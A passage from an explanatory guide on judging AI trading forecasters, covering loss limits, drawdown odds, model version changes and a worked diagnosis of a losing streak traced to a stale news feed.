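The right threshold depends on the consequences of each mistake. If a false alarm means an hour spent checking the data, a low threshold makes sense. If it means the user abandons a useful system and pays to replace it, they may prefer a higher threshold and rely on other protection in the meantime.

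### Loss limits

Both tests are too slow to protect an account. A loss limit, such as ending all trading when the account falls 10% below its starting value, controls how much money the user loses before finding out whether the cause is bad luck, a broken data feed or a model with no skill.

Reaching the limit says little about the model. If a strategy has an average annual return μ and volatility σ, and always bets the same amount, the chance that it will ever fall a share d below its starting value is about

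e^(−2 × μ × d ÷ σ²).

A strategy with an average return of 8% a year and a volatility of 16% makes money in the long run, but it has a 54% chance of falling 10% below its starting value at some point. If the limit for stopping is a 20% loss instead of 10%, the chance of reaching it is 29%. Making smaller bets is usually better than loosening the limit. Halving every bet halves the average return and the volatility, and reduces the chance of reaching the 10% limit to 29%.

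Barton and colleagues compared the actual exits of the agents on their newer platform with a rule that would have closed every position at a fixed stop-loss or profit target. The rule would have improved the result by 39 basis points (0.39%) per position, with an interval from 21.3 to 56.5. About 60% of the gain came from avoiding liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position bought with borrowed money because its losses are too large. Such limits reduced the damage from poor forecasts, but none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the agents profitable.

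Software also needs to enforce limits, since a model may not act on a warning in its prompt. In 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, Barton and colleagues' agents stated how far the price could move before liquidation, but they chose the same bet sizes anyway. Those that stated the distance were liquidated more often, at 5.8% compared with 1.2%. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of academic trading systems, reports that even systems with a risk-management role rarely enforce a hard limit. FinMem, for example, becomes more cautious after poor results but has no set loss at which it must sell.

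Software limits can fail too. A quota error left 24 of 35 new positions on Barton and colleagues' platform without their protective orders during one 48-hour period. Hygentra's agents generally did better, and 97.5% of their total loss fell within the stops set at entry. However, the stops failed during the August configuration change described earlier, and one agent held more than its maximum of five positions for 28 days. A user should therefore test a limit before relying on it and, if possible, set a second one at the broker.

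### When the vendor changes the model

A hit rate describes a model used with a particular prompt and data supply. If the vendor replaces the model, the old record is at best indirect evidence about the new one. The chatbots in Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's ten-month test were updated frequently, and Perplexity could send questions to different underlying models without disclosing which one had answered. The test results are therefore better evidence about the services users received than about any single model.

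The sequential test and the CUSUM both have to restart after a model update. If a new version comes out every six months, a user collects only about 125 daily calls per version, and the standard error of each hit rate is about 4.5 percentage points. The sequential test needs 530 calls on average, far more than one version provides.

A user can delay the restart by choosing a fixed version, if the vendor offers one. Otherwise, it helps to run the old and new versions side by side for as long as possible. Only the days on which they disagree can show which is better. If they disagree on 20% of trading days, that gives about 50 days a year, and the better version would have to be right on at least 32 of them to pass a one-sided 5% test.

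The same caution applies to changes in the prompt, the news source or the time of day the model runs. Barton and colleagues ran agents with identical instructions, and the agents' results still differed by about $3,500 in total. If results seem to improve after an update by less than the gap between two identical copies, that is no reason to believe the update helped.

### Diagnosing one streak

Suppose a model forecasts whether a stock index will rise or fall the next day. It was right on 112 of its first 200 forecasts, or 56%. Over those 200 days, the index rose 50% of the time and the model predicted a rise 70% of the time. Its next eight forecasts are all wrong.

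The user's figures do not justify abandoning the model. A 55% forecaster has about a 17% chance of such a streak somewhere in 208 calls. Before the streak, the record favoured a 55% forecaster over a coin-flipper by about 4 to 1, and it still does by 1.8 to 1. The CUSUM score has risen from 2 to 10, but the threshold the user chose at the start is 15. The account is down 6%, and the loss limit is 10%.

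The forecasts themselves are more suspicious, because all eight were "down", an answer the model had previously given on only 30% of days. If its answers were independent from day to day, the chance of eight "downs" in a row anywhere in the record would be about 1%. Real forecasts do repeat, because market conditions last more than a day, but this run is unusual enough to justify reading the prompts.

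The prices in all eight prompts are current, but the headlines are the same three stories about a banking scare because the news feed stopped updating the evening before the first miss. Two other models with a working feed were right on five and six of the eight days, so the market wasn't unusually hard to predict.

The user repairs the feed without changing the prompt and reruns the same version of the model several times for each of the eight days, because its answers vary. With the correct headlines, its usual answer is "up" for five of the days. This makes the broken feed the most likely cause of most of the streak, but the five answers don't count as correct forecasts because the user already knows that the index rose on all eight days.

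The eight misses lost money, so they stay in the whole system's record, but they are weak evidence of how well the model forecasts with current news. The user restarts the CUSUM at zero, adds a check that blocks any forecast when the newest headline is more than a day old, and resumes with half-size bets. If the model had seen the right headlines and still forecast "down" every day, the user would have had no such repair to make and would have kept the CUSUM running from 10, five net misses from its alarm.
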